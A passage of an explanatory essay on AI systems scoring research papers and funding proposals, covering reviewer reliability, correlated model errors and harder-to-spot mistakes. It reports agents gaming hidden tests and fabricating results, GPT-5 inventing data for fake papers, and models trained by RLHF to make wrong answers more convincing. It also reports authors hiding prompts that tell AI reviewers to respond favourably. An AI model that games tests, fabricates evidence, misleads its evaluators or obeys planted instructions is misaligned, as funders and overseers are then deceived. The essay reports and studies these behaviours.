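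A proxy that leaves something out can also be safe if the system cannot reduce the omitted thing. Suppose the designers of the recommendation system require diversity and well-being to stay at 4 or above. Revenue and engagement can then each rise to about 5.8, and the true value is 19.7, compared with 14.1 without the requirement and 18 at the start. To set such a minimum, the designers need to recognise that diversity is worth protecting and have a way of checking it that the system cannot manipulate, but they don't need to know exactly how much it matters.

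## What happens when AI scores decide which inventions and research are backed

In the advice service example, an overrated reply affected one woman. Suppose instead that a foundation can fund only a few of 1,000 designs for cheap water filters and ranks them by a language model's score. An error in the score can now spread. The foundation gives money and attention to an overrated filter, and other investors take the grant as a sign that the filter is good. Next year's applicants study the winners and write similar proposals. Developers then train later evaluators on records of successful filters, and most of those filters had funding.

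Kelsey Piper raised this worry in 2021. Most of the evidence since then comes from peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication. Machine-learning conferences publish many of their reviews and decisions, and their reviewers were early users of AI. Funders of inventions publish much less, so there is less evidence about them.

### How reliable human reviewers are

Human reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10 per cent of its submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A committee that accepted a quarter of papers at random would reject about three quarters of those the other accepted. The committees therefore did better than chance,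 but whether a paper was accepted depended heavily on who reviewed it.

Individual reviewers agree even less. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) analysed 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, another large machine-learning conference. The rank correlation between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two was only 0.20.

Reviewers also tend to favour familiar ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found that experts gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals.

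One possible way to check reviewers' judgment is to count how often other papers later cite the work they scored. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of NeurIPS that found no correlation between reviewers' scores and the later citations of accepted papers. An AI evaluator could therefore make many mistakes and still improve on the present system. However, the finding does not show that the reviewers had no insight, since they may have been good at rejecting the worst papers. Citations are also a flawed measure, because authors cite their own work, colleagues trade references, and some journals press authors to cite them.

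### How closely AI scores match reviewers' scores

Many peer reviews already involve AI. Baumann and colleagues used a detector's labels to estimate that AI wrote 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. A survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, described in TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale*, found that more than half used AI when judging papers. One attraction is the low cost, which *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) puts at about 5.8 cents per AI review.

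Giving reviewers access to AI does not necessarily change the outcome of peer review. The conference ICML randomly assigned some of its 2026 reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. However, 22.5 per cent of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model anyway, which would have made the two groups more alike. AI also only assisted reviewers in this experiment, and its scores did not decide which papers were accepted.

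In November 2026, Guo had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review ICLR 2027 submissions. The conference had not yet decided on the papers, so the models could not have memorised the decisions. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4 and estimated its percentile among all submissions. On 99 papers, the percentiles from Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.44 with the average rating of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third reviewer's ratings. On 119 papers, two OpenAI models reached 0.31 and 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the third reviewer. The uncertainty ranges for the differences just include zero, so these models ranked papers about as well as an extra human reviewer, and possibly better.

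The scores changed far more between model versions than the rankings did. On a sample of 24 papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82 per cent of those it reviewed 3 or 4. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for only 12 per cent, and human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31 per cent of their reviews. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, the share rated 3 or 4 fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions. When Guo told the models that the conference accepts about 30 per cent of papers, the gap on the smaller sample widened, with the older version at 92 per cent and the newer at 12. A foundation that funded every filter above a fixed score could stop funding almost all of them after a software update, even if the applications were no worse. Choosing the top few by rank would be safer, since the two versions' percentiles had a correlation of 0.73 on a separate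 set of 57 papers.

Models from different companies also differ in how high they score papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers, and their average scores ranged from 3.95 to 8.43. The strictest, Claude Haiku, rated 7 per cent of the papers "weak accept" or better, while the most generous rated 99 per cent that highly.

A funder that can back only a few projects mainly needs to identify the best ones, and several models do this poorly. Guo collected papers that had won awards at major conferences and excluded any that a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol rated 16 of the remaining 20 at 1 or 2, and its median percentile for award winners was the same as for ordinary submissions. Gemini 4 Argon did better, with median percentiles of 77 for the winners and 58 for the others. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three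 models with human reviewers on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The models generally rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but only the human ratings separated papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters.

Other comparisons give mixed results. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measured how closely each reviewer's score matched the average of the other reviewers' scores on 504 papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 out of 1, while the average human reviewer scored 0.835. A reviewer can do well on this measure by giving every paper a middling score, since that is rarely far from the average. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared models' scores with average human scores on 50 papers and found a correlation of 0.62 for one model and −0.01 for another.

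Baumann and colleagues compared how well human and AI scores predicted acceptance for 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and one AI review. The human scores ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 82.2 per cent of the time, and the AI scores did so 71.0 per cent of the time. But the committees had read both sets of scores before deciding and may have given the human reviews more weight, so part of the difference may reflect the human reviewers' influence on the decisions rather than better judgment.

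AI does better at written comments. Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked 45 scientists to check 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent on a combined measure of whether its criticisms were correct, significant and backed by evidence, compared with 48.2 per cent for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised an issue that no human had raised. However, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, and they often lost track of material in long papers or overstated minor problems.

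The AAAI conference, another large meeting on artificial intelligence, used such comments in its 2026 review process. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers under full review received a labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, alongside the human ones. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. Only 13.8 per cent of reviewers and organisers said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. AI advice without a score has less direct influence on which research is backed.

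Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment in which people screened proposals for early-stage inventions alone, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and written reasons. People who saw a recommendation tended to follow it, especially when it was to reject. The model's errors may therefore determine who gets money even at a foundation that keeps people in charge.

### When others treat the backing as evidence

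Suppose 100 of the 1,000 filters work well, and the model backs 80 per cent of the good filters and 20 per cent of the poor ones. It backs 80 good filters and 180 poor ones, so 31 per cent of the backed filters are good. If a second foundation judges those 260 independently and with the same accuracy, it backs 64 good filters and 36 poor ones, so 64 per cent of the filters with two grants are good.

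If the second foundation uses the same model and gets the same answers, its grant adds no information, and a filter with two grants still has only a 31 per cent chance of being good. But an investor who sees two grants, and whose only mistake is to assume that the foundations judged independently, will put the chance at 64 per cent. The investor's money then makes the filter look even better to the next person.

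TecnoAndroid reports that a journal sent Giovanni Tripepi and Maria Fusaro, two medical researchers in Italy, two identical reviews of one of their papers. The researchers concluded that both reviewers had used the same AI system, and the editor agreed to look for new reviewers.

Using several models helps only if their errors differ. If n evaluators each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of

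σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With σ² = 1 and ten evaluators, this variance is 0.1 if the errors are independent and 0.82 if they correlate at 0.8. In the correlated case, adding evaluators barely helps because the variance can't fall below 0.8. The table shows the earlier best-of-n calculation for the foundation's choice of the top filter out of 1,000, where the best filter has an average true value of 3.24.

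| Evaluators | Error variance of their average | True value of the chosen filter | Error in its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Ten, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.82 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
| Ten, independent errors | 0.1 | 3.09 | 0.31 |

Ten evaluators with strongly correlated errors are thus little better than one, though a panel of ten looks much more convincing.

The correlation between real models' errors depends on the task. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports the most encouraging recent figures. Researchers planted errors in astrophysics papers and recorded which ones each AI reviewing system caught, and the correlations between systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. If evaluators' errors correlated at 0.3, averaging ten evaluators would reduce the error variance to 37% of a single evaluator's.

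Forecasting gives higher figures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 yes/no questions about future events. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, close to the figure in the table. However, the study measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so two forecasters who both correctly give a coin toss a 50 per cent chance will always have identical errors. Some of the correlation therefore comes from unpredictable events and would also appear among human experts. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

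Nobody knows the true quality of each research paper, so researchers can compare only the scores. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. The AI reviewers may share a bias, or they may agree about something real while human scores are too noisy to correlate strongly with anything.

AI reviewers' comments seem to be less diverse than human reviewers' comments. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, 21 per cent of criticisms overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3 per cent between pairs of human reviewers. A second AI reviewer is therefore more likely than a second human reviewer to repeat what the first one found.

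In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set of answers, from 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing each evaluator on a panel with a more accurate one may therefore make the panel less diverse.

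Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will often agree merely because both are right. In its simplest form, the correction is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two models with 90 per cent accuracy, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 91 per cent of questions, k is 0.5, halfway between independent errors and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to take account of the probability that a model gives to each answer.

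The researchers also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The largest of three Qwen models, acting as a judge, marked 71 per cent of the smallest Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This suggests that a proposal written with a model similar to a foundation's AI evaluator could have an advantage.

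Shared errors matter to applicants as well as to funders. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms each picked a quarter of applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the models ranked them, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and independent human experts would have rejected many of them too. But an applicant whom the models wrongly undervalued had few other firms to turn to.

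### Applicants learn what scores well

Applicants have always adapted to their judges, and this is often useful. According to ICML's retrospective on the programme, a Google tool gave authors private feedback on about 4,500 papers before the ICML 2026 deadline, each within about 30 minutes. An author who corrects a faulty proof because of such feedback improves both the paper and its score.

Baumann and colleagues tested whether rewriting alone could raise a paper's AI review score. They gave language models 60 papers and their AI reviews, and asked them to rewrite the papers without running new experiments. Each rewrite cost about $0.25. Across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and AI reviewers, the papers gained an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewritten versions used both cautious words, such as "may", and emphatic words, such as "robust", more often. Some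 also added interpretations that the results did not support.

Baumann and colleagues call this paper laundering. Some rewritten papers may have been easier to read, which a reviewer could fairly reward. But the rewriting also made the papers more alike. The average similarity between their opening sections rose by 6.5 per cent, as measured by a language model's numerical summaries of the text. If every applicant to the foundation did the same, the evaluator would have fewer real differences to judge by, and good and bad designs alike could get a good score more easily.

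Some authors have tried to manipulate AI reviewers directly. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 papers, posted online by July 2025, with hidden text that instructed an AI reviewer to respond favourably. A person reading the page can't see this text, but a model that receives the file as text will process it. Conferences can ban hidden instructions and search for them, but they can hardly forbid authors to polish their writing.

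For *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place. GPT-5 invented the data and used tricks such as exaggerating improvements, comparing its method only with weak alternatives, or hiding a gap in a proof. Three OpenAI models then reviewed the papers. To set a realistic pass mark, the researchers had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 and chose the mark that would accept a share closest to the conference's own rate of about 32 per cent.

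At that mark, 67 per cent of the fabricated papers with exaggerated improvements passed, roughly twice the rate for real submissions. At a slightly lower mark, 82 per cent passed. One of the reviewing models, o3, flagged integrity concerns in 38 per cent of these papers but still gave a third of those a passing score.

The researchers then asked the reviewers to look explicitly for fabrication, using 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers that drew a warning rose from 57 to 86 per cent, but the share that passed also rose, from 28 to 44 per cent. The best detector classified 67 per cent of the papers correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

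These three reviewing models are now old. They also saw only the text of each paper and could not rerun code or ask for data, so they had little chance of detecting careful fabrication. Human reviewers seldom rerun experiments either, and the researchers did not test how many of the papers would have fooled people. The weak link between the warnings and the scores is more revealing, because the models flagged problems that their scores did not reliably reflect. A foundation that read only the final score would miss the warning.

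In automated research, the applicant can be a program that proposes ideas, runs experiments, and keeps whatever scores best. It can try thousands of variations to learn what the evaluator rewards, which a human applicant might need a year to learn. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls the loss from choosing the top-scored of many attempts an "overfitting tax". Akhbari describes a system in which AI agents tried to improve a method for training models. Some ran the same method many times with different random starting points and shared only the best result. Others submitted both possible answers to a hidden test question and worked out the right one from the scores. Akhbari also cites a benchmark in which 8 of 10 audited research tasks contained fabricated or invalid results.

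### Later evaluators learn from what was selected

Developers need records of past successes to train a new evaluator. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations as that record. It pairs papers from the same field and year, and trains a model to pick the one with significantly more citations from their titles and abstracts. It then uses this model as a reward model to train a second one to propose research ideas with high potential impact.

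Citations contain information that a single reviewer's opinion lacks, because they come from many researchers over several years. But researchers are more likely to cite papers they have seen, and more of them see a paper that has a large grant or appears at a prestigious conference. If an AI score helped a paper gain that attention, its citations partly reflect the score. The new model then learns to favor the same kinds of work as the old evaluator, and the idea generator learns to propose such work.

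The foundation's records can go wrong in the same way. Suppose half of all ceramic filters and half of all cloth filters work well, but an early evaluator undervalues cloth. Of 100 designs of each kind, it backs 20 ceramic and 2 cloth. Ten ceramic filters and one cloth filter succeed. If developers count every unfunded design as a failure, ceramic appears to succeed 10 per cent of the time and cloth 1 per cent, so the next evaluator will also undervalue cloth, with data that seems to support it. Counting only the funded designs removes that bias, since half of each kind succeeded, but leaves just two cloth filters to learn from.

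This may already be happening in peer review. The detector's labels suggest that AI wrote about a fifth of the ICLR 2026 reviews. If so, a model trained to predict those reviews will partly learn to predict the output of earlier models. Human-written reviews will also reflect AI opinions if reviewers adopt the views of the AI tools they consult.

Political scientists have had a similar argument about journals. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared 134 paid human reviews with reviews by Claude Opus. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*, former journal editors who judged ten randomly chosen pairs preferred the AI review 87 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 picked it every time. King and Worthington suggest that journals could skip routine human reviews, but warn that AI reviews might push science towards "homogenous arguments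 and conclusions".

Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls the study provocative but overclaimed. He describes critics' worry that a journal's prompt would lock in whatever standards were dominant when the editors wrote it. Human reviewers also enforce dominant standards, but a new generation eventually replaces them. A prompt and a model trained on the results it helped to produce can keep those standards in force for longer.

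### Predicting what later proves right

Funders would rather know which ideas will work than what reviewers will think of them. Researchers have separately tested whether AI can predict which ideas succeed.

A small model can learn to compare research ideas with useful accuracy. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model a research goal and two ideas, and asked which would do better on a benchmark. After training on past examples, the model was right 77.1 per cent of the time, up from 20.1 per cent. The earlier figure is worse than chance, so part of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the required form. The outcome being predicted is a measured result, but a benchmark is a proxy too, and an idea can do well on one without being useful elsewhere.

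*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared how well people and GPT-4o could forecast 100 advances in AI from the same evidence. People answered 73.0 per cent of yes/no questions correctly and GPT-4o 52.5 per cent, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and far stronger models have replaced it, so this is weak evidence about what an AI evaluator could do now.

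*SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. They were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time, and human experts about 20 per cent. But the experts were better at judging which of their predictions to trust. They were right 80 per cent of the time on questions they considered predictable and 5 per cent on those they considered unpredictable. The models lacked this ability, so a foundation could act on only the experts' confident forecasts but could not select the models' reliable forecasts in the same way.

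Other work is more favourable to forecasting in general. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) notes that groups of researchers can predict, to a meaningful extent, which published findings will hold up when the study is repeated. Forecasts of citations are also better than chance. *MIRAI* (2026) cites an earlier model that reached a rank correlation of 0.436 on computational linguistics papers, but citations measure attention, which is only loosely tied to whether a paper is right.

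Successful start-up founders are rarer still. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on anonymised profiles of company founders. They measured each model's *precision*, the share of its chosen founders who went on to succeed. Picking founders at random from the market gives a precision of 1.9 per cent, and leading investment firms achieve about 2.9 times that. DeepSeek-V3 achieved more than six times the random baseline, and most of the models beat the human benchmarks.

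High precision can hide how many successes a model misses. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) gives GPT-5's precision on VCBench as 59.0 per cent and its F0.5 score as 16.2 per cent. This score combines precision P with *recall* R, the share of all successful founders that the model picked:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Solving for R gives about 0.04, so GPT-5 picked roughly 4 of every 100 founders who succeeded. That might be enough for an investor who needs only a few successful investments. But if every investor used the model, the other 96 founders would struggle to raise money.

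Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, can mislead even more. In a market where 1.9 per cent of companies succeed, a program that always predicted failure would be right 98.1 per cent of the time. *CrunchLLM* (2025) reports more than 80 per cent accuracy on start-up data, which is hard to interpret without knowing the share of successes in that data.

Business success is also not a fully independent check on a model's predictions, because investors' money helps companies hire staff and survive a bad year. Anonymising founders' profiles stops a model from recognising them but doesn't remove this effect, so a model could still predict success well by learning whom investors like. To separate the effect of funding from a company's own merits, someone would have to fund some companies regardless of their scores and see how they did.

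### When an AI judge would narrow the gap

An AI judge is most likely to help where someone can check its answers against facts. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had a language model reanalyse the original data from 180 published studies. It produced a usable estimate for 169 of them and reached the same overall conclusion as the original in 80 per cent of those. In the subset that people had also reanalysed, the model agreed with the original in 95 per cent of studies, compared with 83 per cent for the people. Agreement with a published result does not prove the result is true. But people can inspect the model's analysis, and a foundation that checked every applicant's data this way would catch problems that human reviewers rarely have time to look for.

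Where there is no such check, an AI judge can still help by making different mistakes from people. Suppose the average score from a panel of three reviewers has an error variance of 1, and a model's score does too. If their errors are independent, averaging the two scores cuts the variance to 0.5, so the foundation gains a lot even though the model is no better than the panel. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the variance is 0.9 and the gain is small. A model trained to imitate the panel as closely as possible is therefore less useful alongside it than an equally accurate model trained on outcomes, because it shares more of the panel's errors.

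Replacing the panel with the model leaves the error variance at 1 and saves money, which may be a reasonable trade for a single foundation. The situation changes if ten foundations all switch to the same model. When each had its own panel and funded a quarter of its applicants, a typical filter rejected by one panel had nine other chances. If the panels decided independently, all ten would reject it about 6 per cent of the time. With one shared model, a filter rejected by one foundation is rejected by all ten.

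## Why the errors of better systems can be harder to find

Kelsey Piper expected that once AI systems stopped giving answers as absurd as Delphi's on genocide, their remaining mistakes would be hard to notice. For example, if ten foundations reject a good water filter on one model's advice, the filter may never reach a village, so nobody learns that the model was wrong. Mistakes could become harder to notice in several ways, and the simplest is arithmetical.

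### Which errors training removes

Suppose a foundation's model makes 100 errors in scoring a year's applications. The staff who check the scores would notice 70 of them, such as a high score for a container that cannot hold water. The other 30 look right to the staff, such as a high score for a filter that clogs after six months. The developers retrain the model on the staff's corrections, which removes 90 per cent of the visible errors. The corrections never include the hidden errors, so retraining removes only 10 per cent of those, as a side effect. The last column shows what would happen if hidden errors fell as fast as visible ones.

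| | Before training | After training | If hidden errors fall as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the staff can see | 70 | 7 | 7 |
| Errors hidden from the staff | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| All errors | 100 | 34 | 10 |
| Share the staff can see | 70% | 21% | 70% |

The retrained model makes fewer errors of both kinds, two thirds fewer in total. But a manager who knows that the staff used to catch 70 per cent of errors, and who now hears of only 7, would estimate that the model makes 10 errors when it actually makes 34.

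This result depends on the assumption that training removes visible errors faster than hidden ones. If a share v of the visible errors and a share h of the hidden ones survive training, the staff can see

70v / (70v + 30h)

of those that remain. Only the ratio of h to v matters, and in the example h is nine times v. If the two are equal, the staff still see 70 per cent and the manager's estimate is right. If hidden errors fall faster, the staff see more than 70 per cent.

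The assumption is most plausible when a system improves through people's corrections, as Delphi+ did when its developers trained it on errors that users had noticed. Other improvements need not fix visible errors more often than hidden ones. A model that learns more about materials from a larger body of text may stop overrating filters that clog, even if no checker knows about the problem. The percentages in the example are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure because someone would have to find the hidden errors to count them.

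Whether hidden errors do more damage than before depends on how people respond to the improvement. If the staff keep checking, 27 errors get past them, compared with 30 before training. If they see so few errors that they stop checking, all 34 get through, which is more than before training. Heavier use can also outweigh a lower error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

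### Fewer errors, less attention

The staff in this example stayed as alert as before, but people may become less attentive as errors become rare. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

People who check a system less carefully catch a smaller share of its errors, but they do not necessarily let more errors through. If a model's errors fall from 100 to 10 and its checkers used to miss 30, then even checkers who stop looking will miss only 10. Inattention can outweigh the improvement only if the improvement is modest, or if people use the system much more or trust it with decisions where each error does more harm.

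*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people oversee AI agents. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short tasks each and a coding agent with planted mistakes. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks missed.

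Although the programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions, they missed 43 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so their confidence was little use as a warning.

A visible failure seemed to make the programmers more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. Overall, the programmers did no better on silent defects after seeing a visible failure than before. They caught 28 per cent of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 per cent in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had turned out. Practice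 may explain some of this improvement.

The agent was equally unreliable for everyone, so the experiment shows that people miss errors when nothing draws attention to them, but not that they would miss more with a better agent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the product a good record, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. These figures show how closely the radiologists followed the suggestions, but not how much of their trust came from the first 10.

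People can also fail to notice when a system gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants worked with a diagnostic AI whose reliability declined during the experiment. Afterwards, only six reported noticing the decline, though 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust fell slightly, so some participants may have sensed a problem without identifying it.

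### Errors that look like answers

A system can also improve by replacing obvious failures with a mixture of right answers and plausible wrong ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found this in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, tested on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting a schedule. Early models often produced text that didn't answer the question. Larger models trained to follow instructions were right more often, but they also gave more wrong answers because they almost always answered.

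Zhou and colleagues then asked people to judge the models' answers. People often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they recognised as difficult. They judged answers reliably only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which anyone can check by comparing the letters. These models are now old, and the study did not include systems that use tools or reason at length.

A fluent explanation may make a plausible error even more convincing. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that when a recommendation is coherent, doctors are less likely to work out an alternative and so more likely to accept it uncritically. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested the claim directly.

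The person checking a system's work may also know less than the system. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. How often participants used AI agents made no measurable difference. A user who knows less about a subject than the system does is in much the same position as those beginners.

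Physics offers an example of how errors can change as systems improve. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems. Most would take a world expert about a day or less, but the team doubts that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50. Five AI agents with web access tried the problems.

| Agent's model | Problems solved out of 50 |
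|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 |

Some of the weaker agents' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. For example, Gemini and GLM applied a published paper's five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem. Opus made fewer errors, and Chandra and colleagues describe them as subtle. In one, it used starting conditions from a relevant paper instead of the ones the problem specified.

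This fits Piper's prediction that the remaining errors would be harder to notice, but the number of errors also fell steeply. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, solved every problem that any other agent solved, so its improvement did not come with new failures in this test. Each agent attempted the set only once, and the researchers did not measure how often a physicist would have missed the subtle errors.

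### Training that rewards approval

Hidden errors can also increase if training rewards a system for convincing its evaluator. The extreme case is the evaluation simulator, which gives the answer its evaluator would believe. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

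The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one built from people's judgments of answers and arguments on this task and the other from general chatbot preferences. In the second task, a model wrote a short program. To imitate people who test programs with a few simple inputs, the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for the problem. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now obsolete.

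After training the models, the researchers recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each passage answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments. The table compares their judgments of each model before and after training. "Wrong answers approved" covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

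| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Evaluators' errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy, although people approved their answers more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance. They spent the full three minutes on passages both before and after the model was trained, and slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not making less effort.

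After training, the models' mistakes were harder to spot. When answering questions about passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programs the trained model wrote were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test that the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

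Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The program had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, and the reward models were not given the passages. This kept the model from learning to answer correctly and the reward models from assessing its accuracy, so sounding persuasive was the main way left to earn a higher reward.

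Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they trained the newer model on the cut passages, it learned little, but its accuracy still did not fall as the reward rose. The original result may therefore depend partly on the older model. They also found that about a third of the programming prompts had been cut, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations.

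The figures for the passages are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and say that systems trained on user feedback have misled people in practice. The flaw in the experiment also suggests that the risk is greatest when neither the reward nor the model has access to the facts that determine the right answer. A reward model that rates advice about a family quarrel may be in this position, because it has only the user's account.

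### When people prefer the machine's ethics

Moral advice has no answer key, so researchers often ask people to rate it. Language models do well on this measure. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni et al., 2024), 299 adults in the United States rated moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They rated the AI's reasoning higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When later asked to guess the source, they did better than chance, possibly because the AI's answers seemed better.

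Danica Dillion, who led the 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 with people's ratings, later compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with an expert in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025). Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice in The Ethicist, a New York Times column.

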